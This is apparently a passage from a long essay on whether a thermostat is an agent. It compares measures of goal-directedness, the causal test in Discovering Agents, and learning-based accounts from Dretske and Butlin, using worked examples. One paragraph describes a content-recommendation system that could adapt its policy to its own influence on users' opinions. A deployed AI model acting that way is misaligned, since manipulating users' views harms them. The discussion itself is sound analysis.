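The rest of the objection concerns changed conditions. Suppose that, after the 20 observations in the example of the observer with ten goals, somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. The room gets colder, and the thermostat switches the heater on at ten more cold readings. If the observer assumes that an agent would know about the alteration, these are ten mistakes, and the probability of agency falls from 0.54 to less than one in a million. So a Bayesian observer can use such evidence, provided that the record contains it.

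But the observer might instead assume that the agent still believes the heater heats. All 30 actions are then correct given that belief, and the probability rises to 0.60. The general framework in Orseau and colleagues' paper allows agents to have imperfect models of their environment and to learn. An agent that learns would eventually notice that the heater was making things worse, so persisting in the mistake counts against agency only if the observer expects agents to learn.

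### Measuring goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does, and it does not use a device description.

They first need a model of how somebody with a given goal would behave at any level of competence. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then choose the level at which this policy best predicts what the system does. For a single decision, the score is:

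average log probability of the actual action under that policy − log probability of the action under random choice

In their example, a mouse can tell whether cheese is to its left or its right, each equally likely, and it walks towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, while random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the highest score possible for a choice between two actions.

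This mouse has the same structure as a thermostat, with one binary reading, one binary action and one outcome that depends on both. If "left" and "right" become "cold" and "warm", and the cheese becomes a temperature near 20 degrees, every number stays the same. A thermostat that always switches correctly therefore gets the maximum of 0.69 per decision, and so does a miswired one that always heats warm rooms and never cold ones. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result in a footnote because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They note that adding a sign could make the miswired thermostat's score negative.

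The measure excludes some thermostats. If somebody disconnects the heater, the thermostat can no longer affect the temperature, so it scores zero for any goal about temperature, even though its switch still clicks on and off. Easy goals also tend to score lower than hard ones. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, because more policies then did well. By the same reasoning, a room that stays within a degree of 20 is better evidence of a goal than one that stays between 10 and 30. Neither result helps to exclude an ordinary working thermostat.

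The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. For example, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions if the observer allows enough goals. The score covers only conditions that actually occur, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests under altered conditions might separate true goals from goals that happen to fit the observed behavior.

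Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its path through the maze may be the same in each case. The same problem arises with the thermostat once it settles into its cycle. "Keep the room near 20 degrees" and "run the heater one step in three" then predict identical behaviour until somebody opens a window. This is a good argument against inferring a single true goal from behaviour, but a weaker one against Orseau and colleagues, who never claimed that their probability was independent of the observer.

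Two other measures from 2025 also compare a system's behaviour with the best possible behaviour and with either the worst possible or random behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) places a system on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is the best that its own capabilities allow. The scale is meant to distinguish weak systems from unmotivated ones. A thermostat can only read a temperature and flip a switch, and it makes nearly full use of both abilities, so it would score close to 1. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a policy's chance of reaching a goal with the highest and lowest chances any policy could have. From 18 degrees, the thermostat is certain to bring the room within half a degree of 20 after three steps, while the worst policy is certain to fail, so the thermostat gets the highest score on this measure.

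### Goals that random rewards would favour

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, bring back a comparison between two sources of policies. They imagine drawing a policy in one of two ways. The first picks a policy at random from all those possible. The second picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is how much more often the second method produces it:

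G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

A policy that is optimal for many different rewards gets a high score, and a score of 1 means the policy provides no evidence either way.

In a simple model of a thermostat, the room is either cold or warm, heating always makes it warm at the next step, and waiting always makes it cold. There are four policies, so random choice produces the thermostat's policy a quarter of the time. If each of the four possible transitions has a random reward between −1 and 1, and each later step is worth 0.9 times the one before, the thermostat's policy of alternating between cold and warm is optimal for about 29 per cent of reward functions. Its score is 1.17, which corresponds to a probability of 0.54 that it came from a reward. This example is not from the paper, but the result is almost exactly the same as the one Orseau and colleagues give for the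 thermostat.

The result might differ for larger rooms. Xu and Rivera also test *sparse* rewards, which attach to only a few transitions, to rule out convoluted goals that fit any behaviour. A thermostat's goal is about as sparse as a goal can be. In their experiments with random ten-state environments, the best sign that a policy came from a reward was that it seldom stayed in the same state. A thermostat that moved such a room towards one state and held it there would stay put in only one of the ten states, while a random policy would stay put in at least two or three, so by this measure the thermostat looks goal-directed. But they also argue loosely that policies that look only one step ahead should score low, because many other policies do equally well by the same reward. They did not test a thermostat, so it is unclear which consideration would outweigh the other.

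They also describe a measure by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy that gives a clearer result. It takes the length of the shortest program that achieves a goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal (together with the choice of programming language). A system scores high if its goal is short and every adequate program is long. For the thermostat both lengths are small and nearly equal, so its score should be close to zero. Random policies also score near zero, because no short goal describes them. Of all the measures in this family, Kosoy's comes closest to excluding the thermostat on general grounds, because the thermostat's goal is no shorter to state than its rule. The same reasoning would exclude any simple system, including an animal if one line of code could do everything it does.

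### Looking inside again

Recent work on language models suggests that behaviour alone may not be enough evidence for attributing goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the goal was guiding it. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An observer who considers only the goal square has to treat these moves as errors, though they may well reflect a second goal or a habit from training.

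Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on behaviour. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and a system with a bad goal may behave well when that serves its purpose. They therefore trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information out of a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the model's position and the goal, and plans several moves long. In a thermostat, the same kind of inspection would find a temperature reading and a setpoint but no plan. This distinguishes the two systems by what happens inside them, not by their behaviour, and Arghal and colleagues do not say how much of a map or a plan a system would need. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists, among the things mathematicians have yet to supply, definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has either.

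## The view that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects

A mouse that always walks towards cheese and a thermostat that always switches correctly get the same score on the maximum entropy measure, because the records of their behaviour have the same structure. Kenton and colleagues think the two differ in how they respond when their actions have different effects. If an experimenter moves the cheese permanently, the mouse will learn to go the other way. If the experimenter rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. In *Discovering Agents*, they therefore define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

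The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The definition did not change, but by 2024 the abstract described the method built on it more cautiously, as a way to discover "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions. Both conditions matter a good deal to the thermostat's case.

### Two ways to interfere

In a causal model with equations (a *structural causal model*), an intervention replaces one of the equations. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant, such as "heater off" at every temperature, while a soft intervention replaces it with another function, such as "heater on if the room is above 20".

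Normally the modeller fixes the equations, and nothing inside the model can change them. Kenton and colleagues add the equations to the model as variables. In a *mechanised* model, every ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable*, whose value specifies how that ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. Arrows can run between mechanisms, so a change in one may change another.

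Those arrows are unusual because much of causal machine learning assumes that mechanisms are independent of each other. The physical law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. But a firm's pricing policy depends on how its customers respond to prices, and Kenton and colleagues take this kind of dependence as the sign of an agent.

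A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change to how one variable depends on others, made so that the system can respond to it. Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse in the same maze repeatedly, and the mouse can change its policy between rounds but not during one. Making the floor more slippery in every round is a mechanism intervention. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single late round only changes an outcome, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. To find out its policy, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then watches many rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

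### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example has three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right without seeing where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

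A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can arrive on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is there:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the best policy is to go right. The next table gives the same calculation after various mechanism interventions.

| Intervention | p | q | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Best policy |
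|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the move | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Ice makes the move random | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

If the mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. She draws another from the ice's mechanism if the mouse also changes its policy when the ice changes. These arrows run against the order of events, because the distribution of the cheese affects a choice the mouse makes before it reaches the cheese.

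The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake but cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. To detect this, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse's position then has no effect on whether it gets cheese, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The experimenter cannot cut off the effects of getting the cheese in the same way, because in this model it has none. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese *terminal* and the arrow from the ice *non-terminal*.

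An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else. The second condition excludes changes that have nothing to do with consequences. Suppose a permanently overheated room warps a thermostat's switch until it sticks. The thermostat's rule has changed because the room changed, but it would have changed just as much with the heater disconnected.

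### From experiments to a diagram

For each ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included, the first algorithm holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first of the pair and checks whether the second responds. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. Each pair may need many experiments, because a response may occur only at some settings of the other four variables. The algorithm then repeats the tests on the mechanisms with the relevant effects cut off, to find out which arrows are terminal.

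The second algorithm takes this result and labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a utility if one leads out of it. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the mouse, it labels the move as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as an ordinary variable. The experimenter does not have to assume that the mouse is an agent or that it wants cheese.

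### The heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat only briefly and in words, but the same procedure is easy to apply to it. The ordinary variables are the switch, the temperature at the end of the step, and how close that temperature is to 20 degrees. The temperature at the start of the step is background. The mechanisms for the three variables are, respectively, the thermostat's rule, the heater's effect on the room, and the way closeness depends on temperature.

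Suppose someone alters the heater so that running it cools the room by 1.0 degree per step, while the room still loses 0.5 degrees per step with the heater off. Starting at 18 degrees, the thermostat keeps the heater on, and after six steps the room is at 12 degrees instead of the 15 it would have reached with the heater off. A decision-maker who wanted the room near 20 would now leave the heater off in a cold room and run it only in a warm one. The thermostat's rule, "on if below 20", never changes, so the algorithm draws no arrow from the heater's mechanism to the rule.

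The experimenter can also restore the heater and change what counts as success by setting the ideal temperature to 15 degrees, perhaps because the owner now keeps wine in the room. The thermostat still holds the room near 20, so this change produces no arrow either. With no terminal arrows, the second algorithm finds no decisions or utilities. It returns an ordinary causal chain from switch to temperature to closeness, as it does for the paper's own example of a system without agents.

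Kenton and colleagues object that measures of agency based on compression work poorly for systems with only a few possible policies, such as the mouse and the thermostat, which each have a single binary choice. The policy-change test avoids this problem because it needs only two policies and a change in the effects of the system's actions that makes the other policy better.

### Why turning the dial doesn't count

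Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 sets its rule directly, so the change in the rule isn't evidence that the thermostat adapts. The algorithm tests for policy changes that follow from changes elsewhere. Alternatively, the modeller can include the dial as a variable that the thermostat reads. The rule is then "on if the temperature is below the dial setting", and turning the dial doesn't change it.

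The mistake is easiest to make if the modeller defines the last variable as closeness to the dial setting. Turning the dial then changes both the standard of success and the thermostat's rule, so the thermostat seems to have responded to a new goal. The wine example separates the two by changing the standard without touching the dial. Disconnecting the heater also exposes the mistake, because the switch no longer affects the temperature but will still click at 22 instead of 20 after somebody turns the dial. By contrast, a mouse whose moves no longer affected anything would have no reason to change its policy.

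### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram of decisions and utilities if the system is a causal game and meets five assumptions.

The most demanding assumption is that, after any set of mechanism interventions, every agent chooses the policy that maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, given what the other agents do. The theorem also assumes that the experimenter can intervene to make any variable any deterministic function of its causes.

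The proof uses both assumptions. For a given decision and a utility that it affects, the experimenter makes each variable between them copy the one before, so that the utility equals the decision, which is either 0 or 1. An optimal agent chooses 1. When the experimenter inverts the last step, the agent chooses 0 instead, and this change reveals the terminal arrow. If she cuts off the decision's effects, every policy is equally good. The proof then needs a further assumption, that agents rank equally good policies in a fixed order and so never switch between them without a reason. Otherwise, a mouse on random ice might switch from going right to going left, and the algorithm could wrongly count the switch as a response.

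The theorem also assumes that only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms, which comes close to assuming that whatever passes the test is an agent. The theorem shows that the algorithms can find the agents in a system made up of optimal agents and ordinary mechanisms. It does not independently establish that everything with this pattern is an agent, so that claim rests on the definition.

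The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and that the algorithm can separate one agent's decisions and utilities from another's. Kenton and colleagues give two cases where this fails. In one, a robot and the human it assists have the same utility, but only the human knows the human's preferences. The algorithm merges them into a single agent. In the other, an agent's choice directly affects only another agent's payoff. The first agent could still benefit indirectly, because the other would adapt to its policy, but the algorithm does not detect the decision.

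Under weaker conditions, the second algorithm still finds every decision but may also label some non-decisions as decisions. The model must include something the agent cares about enough to shape its behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to.

Real mice are not optimal, and a mouse that never worked out that the ice had reversed its moves would respond to the ice exactly as the thermostat responds to its heater. A failure to adapt is therefore good evidence against agency only if an agent in the same position would have adapted.

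### Being moved by reasons

Kenton and colleagues adopt Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. An agent chooses an action because it expects the action to bring about something it finds desirable, so it would have acted differently if it had expected a different result. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

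The rock that happens to fit a pipe fails this test. If somebody widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and the water runs past it. The randomly filled lookup table fails too, because it would keep giving the old answers under new conditions.

The test also separates a system's aims from its side effects. A driver's tyres warm the road, but he would drive the same way if they cooled it, so he isn't trying to warm the road. Kenton and colleagues apply this test to a proposed design for content recommendation. The system's score depends on clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and according to an earlier analysis, it would have no incentive to manipulate those opinions. But if engineers fit the prediction to data from past users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks and therefore the policy. The system would be adapting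 to its own influence on people, which the usual diagram doesn't show.

The thermostat is a harder case because its designers chose its rule for the effect it would have on the temperature. Kenton and colleagues attribute that reason to the designers and count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

### What it takes to be aware of a change

A person who doesn't know that the heater now cools will also switch it on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues therefore add that the system must be aware of the change. Somebody can tell a person about the change, but it is unclear what it would mean for a thermostat to be aware of anything. The thermostat might fail the test because nobody can inform it rather than because it has no goals. And if awareness means having a belief, the definition relies on a concept at least as difficult as agency.

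The best reply is in an appendix where Kenton and colleagues derive a mechanised model from repeated rounds. Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, and that reward depended on the reward mechanism. If the modeller leaves out the first round's choice and reward, the model has a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. When the modeller then merges the two rounds, this becomes the arrow that their first algorithm is designed to detect.

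Awareness doesn't appear in the derivation. Information about a change reaches the policy through ordinary outcomes, so a system is "aware" of the change if it has gone through enough rounds under the new conditions. A thermostat with a reversed heater has this opportunity too, because its sensor registers a falling temperature at each step, but its rule stays the same.

This reply removes the appeal to belief, but it leaves open how much opportunity to adapt a system should get. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 online essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, points out that adaptation can be fast, as when a person who feels cold dresses more warmly, or slow, as when a species evolves thicker fur. A person can adapt after one sentence of explanation and a mouse after some trials, but a frozen policy has to be retrained. Whether a system "would adapt" depends on which of these opportunities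 the experimenter allows. The mechanised model doesn't represent how long adaptation takes, because it only describes policies after learning has finished. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) studies how goal-directed behaviour emerges over time in systems that contain learning agents.

A rival definition avoids the problem by not requiring the system to find out about anything. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether an observer can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) The beliefs must change by Bayes' rule, and each action must be the best one given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs don't have to be true, so a controller that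 keeps running a reversed heater could count as acting rationally on a false model of the heater. Biehl and Virgo note that their approach, unlike *Discovering Agents*, doesn't consider how the machine came to exist.

They don't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat seems to pass their test. An observer can treat its latest reading as a firm belief about the temperature and choose a reward for which "on if below 20" is the best policy. So a definition that allows any mistaken belief has trouble excluding the thermostat. *Discovering Agents* excludes it by requiring a system to correct its mistake when given enough opportunity.

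### Reflexes and partial adaptation

A commenter on the online summary by Kenton and colleagues doubts that the definition gives a usable procedure. The definition applies to diagrams that somebody has already divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but physical systems are not already divided this way. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He suspects these questions have no objectively right answers and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

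A co-author of the paper replied that repeated rounds provide a natural division, since a mechanism is whatever stays fixed within a round but can change between rounds. He said that a spinal reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers, because the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. He thought the ant was probably similar but that humans were not, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

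The algorithm labels individual variables rather than whole bodies, so a person can be an agent even though her knee-jerk reflex, which is part of her, is not. A model of a patient could include both the direction she walks in and the movement of her knee when a doctor taps it with a hammer. If somebody changed the effects of these movements, she would change her route, but her knee would still jerk. The first variable is therefore a decision, and the second is not.

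Partial adaptation is a more serious problem. The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism responds in the right way to even one change, however slightly. A mouse that learns where the cheese has gone but never learns to handle the reversed ice gets the same label as a mouse that learns both. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in their 2023 essay, which shares three authors with *Discovering Agents*. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs after the change, and which changes of environment and goal it can handle.

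The essay adds four other dimensions: freedom of choice, influence on the world, coherence and self-preservation. It ranks a human as more agentic than a fish, and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat. This doesn't fit easily with the 2022 verdict, since a thing with no agency would hardly belong in such a ranking. The two can be reconciled if the thermostat earns its place on the other dimensions, since it can set the heater in more than one way and affects the room, even though it never adapts on its own. But the essay also describes adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents, and on that dimension the thermostat would score the same as a rock.

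### Which variables the model includes

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the modeller's choice of variables. The three variables in their example are the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. The changes considered include measuring temperature on a different scale. Three modellers who leave out different parts of the example each arrive at different labels.

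| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues consider all three answers reasonable. In the second model, for instance, somebody decided to produce that kind of thermometer to get correct readings. Still, it is awkward for a definition that excludes thermostats to label a thermometer as a decision. It does so because the change of scale comes before anybody builds the thermometer. If the scale changed once the thermometer was on the wall, nothing would adapt. So the answer depends on when the interventions take place as well as on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues require modellers to specify exactly how they would measure and change each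 variable and its mechanism, and the experiments then determine the labels.

Their actor-critic example shows that the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In this type of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic fixed, the actor doesn't respond, because it only follows the critic's predictions. If the experimenter holds the actor fixed instead, the critic does respond. The detailed model therefore contains two agents, neither of which has the reward itself as its utility. A coarser model that leaves out the critic contains one agent that maximises the reward.

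Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. In the discussion of the online summary, one of them guessed, without proof, that whether a system contains any agents would usually stay the same when the level of detail changed, but the number of agents would not. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, object that the original paper gave no argument for the coarse actor-critic model. They supply one by working out when a simple model of agents faithfully summarises a more detailed one.

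Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that every variable is an agent if the modeller may choose any utility function, because every policy is optimal when all outcomes have the same utility. Calling the thermostat an agent in this sense isn't false, but it doesn't help predict anything. They therefore reserve *non-trivial agent* for an agent whose policy differs between at least two contexts. A thermostat with a fixed rule fails that condition whatever utility the modeller gives it. But read literally, the condition admits the thermostat whose switch warps in an overheated room, since its rule differs between contexts and each version is optimal under a constant utility. The 2022 paper's test for terminal arrows excludes this case, so the simpler condition seems to have dropped a useful restriction.

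A further objection is that nobody could carry out these experiments on a large system. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, largely agreed. He wrote that an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment isn't possible, at least not yet. He thought the definition was valuable mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which helps to make informal arguments about agents precise. That is enough for the thermostat, where the experiment is easy to run. It is less help to a developer who wants to know whether a large trained system contains an agent that nobody put there deliberately.

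### Functional agency

The definition has since found users outside the group that proposed it. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on it in a paper from IBM Research about AI systems made up of many interacting parts. They say that a system has *functional agency* if it can do three things: generate actions in the direction of an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relationship changes, so that it does at least as well as before. They treat each ability as a matter of degree and compare several systems, including these:

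| System | Choice of actions | Model of outcomes | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | reacts to the current temperature | none | none |
| Robotic gripper | uses an estimate of the object's position | effects of its own movements | updates its parameters after success or failure |
| Language model | uses the conversation so far | correlations between prompts and responses | uses context |
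| Human | uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | imagined alternatives | reflects on and changes how it learns |

Miehling and colleagues explicitly exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They note that its designers accounted for the physics of the room but that the thermostat contains no model of it.

Requiring an outcome model adds to the original definition, which depends only on whether the policy changes. It brings back a condition on what happens inside the system, though a weaker one than internal search. Policy adaptation and having an outcome model may be connected. The Causal Incentives Working Group, several of whose members co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, reports a result by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that a system needs a causal model to generalise robustly when conditions shift. If so, any system that adapts to a wide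 enough range of changes will also have an outcome model. The result is less informative about a system that adapts to only one change, such as a controller that checks which way its heater works and reverses its rule when necessary.

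## The view that an agent must learn, and whether its maker's learning counts

A controller that checks which way its heater works, and reverses its rule if necessary, still does only what its designer planned for. Some writers require more of an agent, which in their view must find out how its surroundings work and then use that knowledge.

A thermostat doesn't learn. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F. The thermostat keeps the heater running even though the reading never changes.

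### Q-learning and the policy it leaves behind

Vanessa Kosoy, whose measure of goal-directedness compares the length of a goal with the length of the programs that achieve it, argued in an online discussion that an agent must learn. Her reasoning is that a system that doesn't learn would need built-in knowledge of its environment to pursue a goal effectively, and if the environment is complex, that knowledge probably came from an earlier learning algorithm. For example, she counts Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, as an agent, but not the policy it produces.

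Q-learning keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how it corrects these estimates. After each action, the program calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adjusts the old estimate to remove part of the error.

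Suppose a game has two doors. The left door gives 2 points and ends the game. The right door gives no points and leads to a corridor, and walking down the corridor gives 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error.

| Game | What the program does | Left door | Right door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | goes right, walks down the corridor | 1 | 0 | 5 |
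| 3 | goes right, walks down the corridor | 1 | 2.25 | 7.5 |

The right door's estimate rises for the first time in the third game, because the door leads to a place that the program now rates highly. That estimate is already higher than the left door's can ever be.

If training stops here, the result is a frozen policy, "go right, then walk down the corridor". Suppose somebody then removes the 10 points. If the learning program always picks the door with the higher estimate, it stops choosing the right door after six games without a reward, while the frozen policy keeps going right forever.

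Kosoy says much the same about AlphaGo, which she considers a sort of agent only when combined with its training loop, because it could then in principle learn other games. She thinks an ant colony is probably slightly agentic because it can learn something. She also wonders whether "intelligence" would be a better word than "agency" for what she has in mind, and another participant agrees with her claim only if that word is used. His condition is reasonable, because her argument explains where a frozen policy's knowledge came from, but a system that no longer learns can still use that knowledge to pursue a goal.

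### Why the thermostat is connected to the furnace

The philosopher Fred Dretske required learning for a different reason, one that applies even in simple environments. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the argument of his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door. The rising temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This is the *triggering cause*, and it explains why the door opened just then. A separate *structuring cause* explains why the friend connected the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace or the doorbell. He may have wanted to cool the house or let the dog out, or he may have done it as a joke.

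In an ordinary thermostat, the strip's curvature varies reliably with the temperature, so Dretske says that it *indicates* the temperature. Indicating the temperature is also the strip's job, and for Dretske that is enough for it to represent the temperature. He even finds a counterpart to desire. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that the furnace comes on only if the room temperature registered by the strip is below the desired temperature.

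Dretske doesn't deny that the thermostat's internal state means something, but he objects to the structuring cause. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because she knew that it indicated the temperature, so the strip's meaning affected the wiring only through her beliefs and purposes.

In a contrasting case, a rat is in a cage where pressing a lever produces food only while a light is on. At first, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but has no effect on its paws. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food, and after enough repetitions the brain state comes to cause the pressing. If that state had not indicated the light, the connection would not have formed. The state's meaning therefore helps to explain the behaviour, and no engineer has to know what it means. Dretske regards such a state as a belief, or at least a primitive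 version of one. His paper *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) applies this to agency by requiring that an agent's thoughts explain what it does.

Lockery and Stich found that this account fitted well with what neuroscientists then knew about conditioning, though neuroscience had learned much less about learning from rewards than about simpler forms of learning. They thought the account was a poor model of human thought but useful for animal psychology.

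Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. The obvious answer is that plants and simple artefacts would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. Dretske's example of a plant is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. It must have some internal state that tracks the season, but few people would say that thought governs its flowering. Butlin suggests that an agent also needs some independence from the information that went into its original form. This is a better answer, though it comes close to restating the requirement that an agent must learn. Butlin admits that a full justification needs more, and grants Dretske the point in order to move on to another topic.

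Requiring agents to learn might not even exclude all plants. In *Are Plants Cognitive*, Segundo Ortin and Calvo reject the view that plants' responses are hardwired and inflexible, citing evidence of learning and memory.

### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training it received the correct label for each image, and an algorithm adjusted its parameters to make that label more likely. Some pattern of activity in the network came to indicate pandas, and came to produce the label "panda" because it indicated them. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

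Butlin thinks AlexNet lacks *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. Labelling one image has no effect on which image comes next. In the game with two doors, the program learns to choose the right door because it leads to the corridor. Butlin therefore requires a learning process that uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and whose function is to increase some kind of reward over a whole series of interactions.

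This requirement divides systems differently than the requirement of internal search does. The controller that compared eight heating schedules is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But its programmer supplied its model of the room, and Butlin says planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency. He also excludes language models that have learned only to predict the next word, such as the original GPT-3, because their guesses in training don't affect the text they see next. Further training by reinforcement can change this.

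Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about some systems that do learn. They give a bandit algorithm as an example of policy adaptation, but he says such programs are generally not agents, because their choices never change the situation they face next. The mouse on the ice, the example that introduces the causal definition, similarly makes one choice per round and then starts again from the middle square. It would fail Butlin's test if it never learned anything else.

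Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds a second, more demanding level of agency that involves search. Artificial systems that learn by reinforcement satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also search forward through a model of their environment can do something that he thinks may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

### Having learned and being able to learn

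Dretske and Butlin require that a system has already learned, whereas policy adaptation concerns whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects. A Q-learning program that has just started its first game has learned nothing yet, but it would adapt to almost any arrangement of the doors. After its engineers stop the training, it has learned but will no longer adapt. Kosoy requires the ability to learn, so her verdicts on these two cases are closer to Kenton and colleagues' than to Butlin's.

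Butlin considers making agency depend on whether a system can currently learn. He sees some attraction in this but prefers to start with actions, which he defines as outputs with the right kind of cause. On his account, a system gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after its engineers stop it from learning.

Suppose that a Q-learning program controls the heater in the room that loses half a degree per step. The program reads the temperature to the nearest half degree and loses points equal to the square of the temperature's distance from 20. With enough practice, it learns to heat at 19.5 degrees and below and to wait at 20 and above. Its engineers then freeze it so that it stops learning. The frozen program and the thermostat now follow the same rule for every reading, but by Butlin's criterion only the program is an agent.

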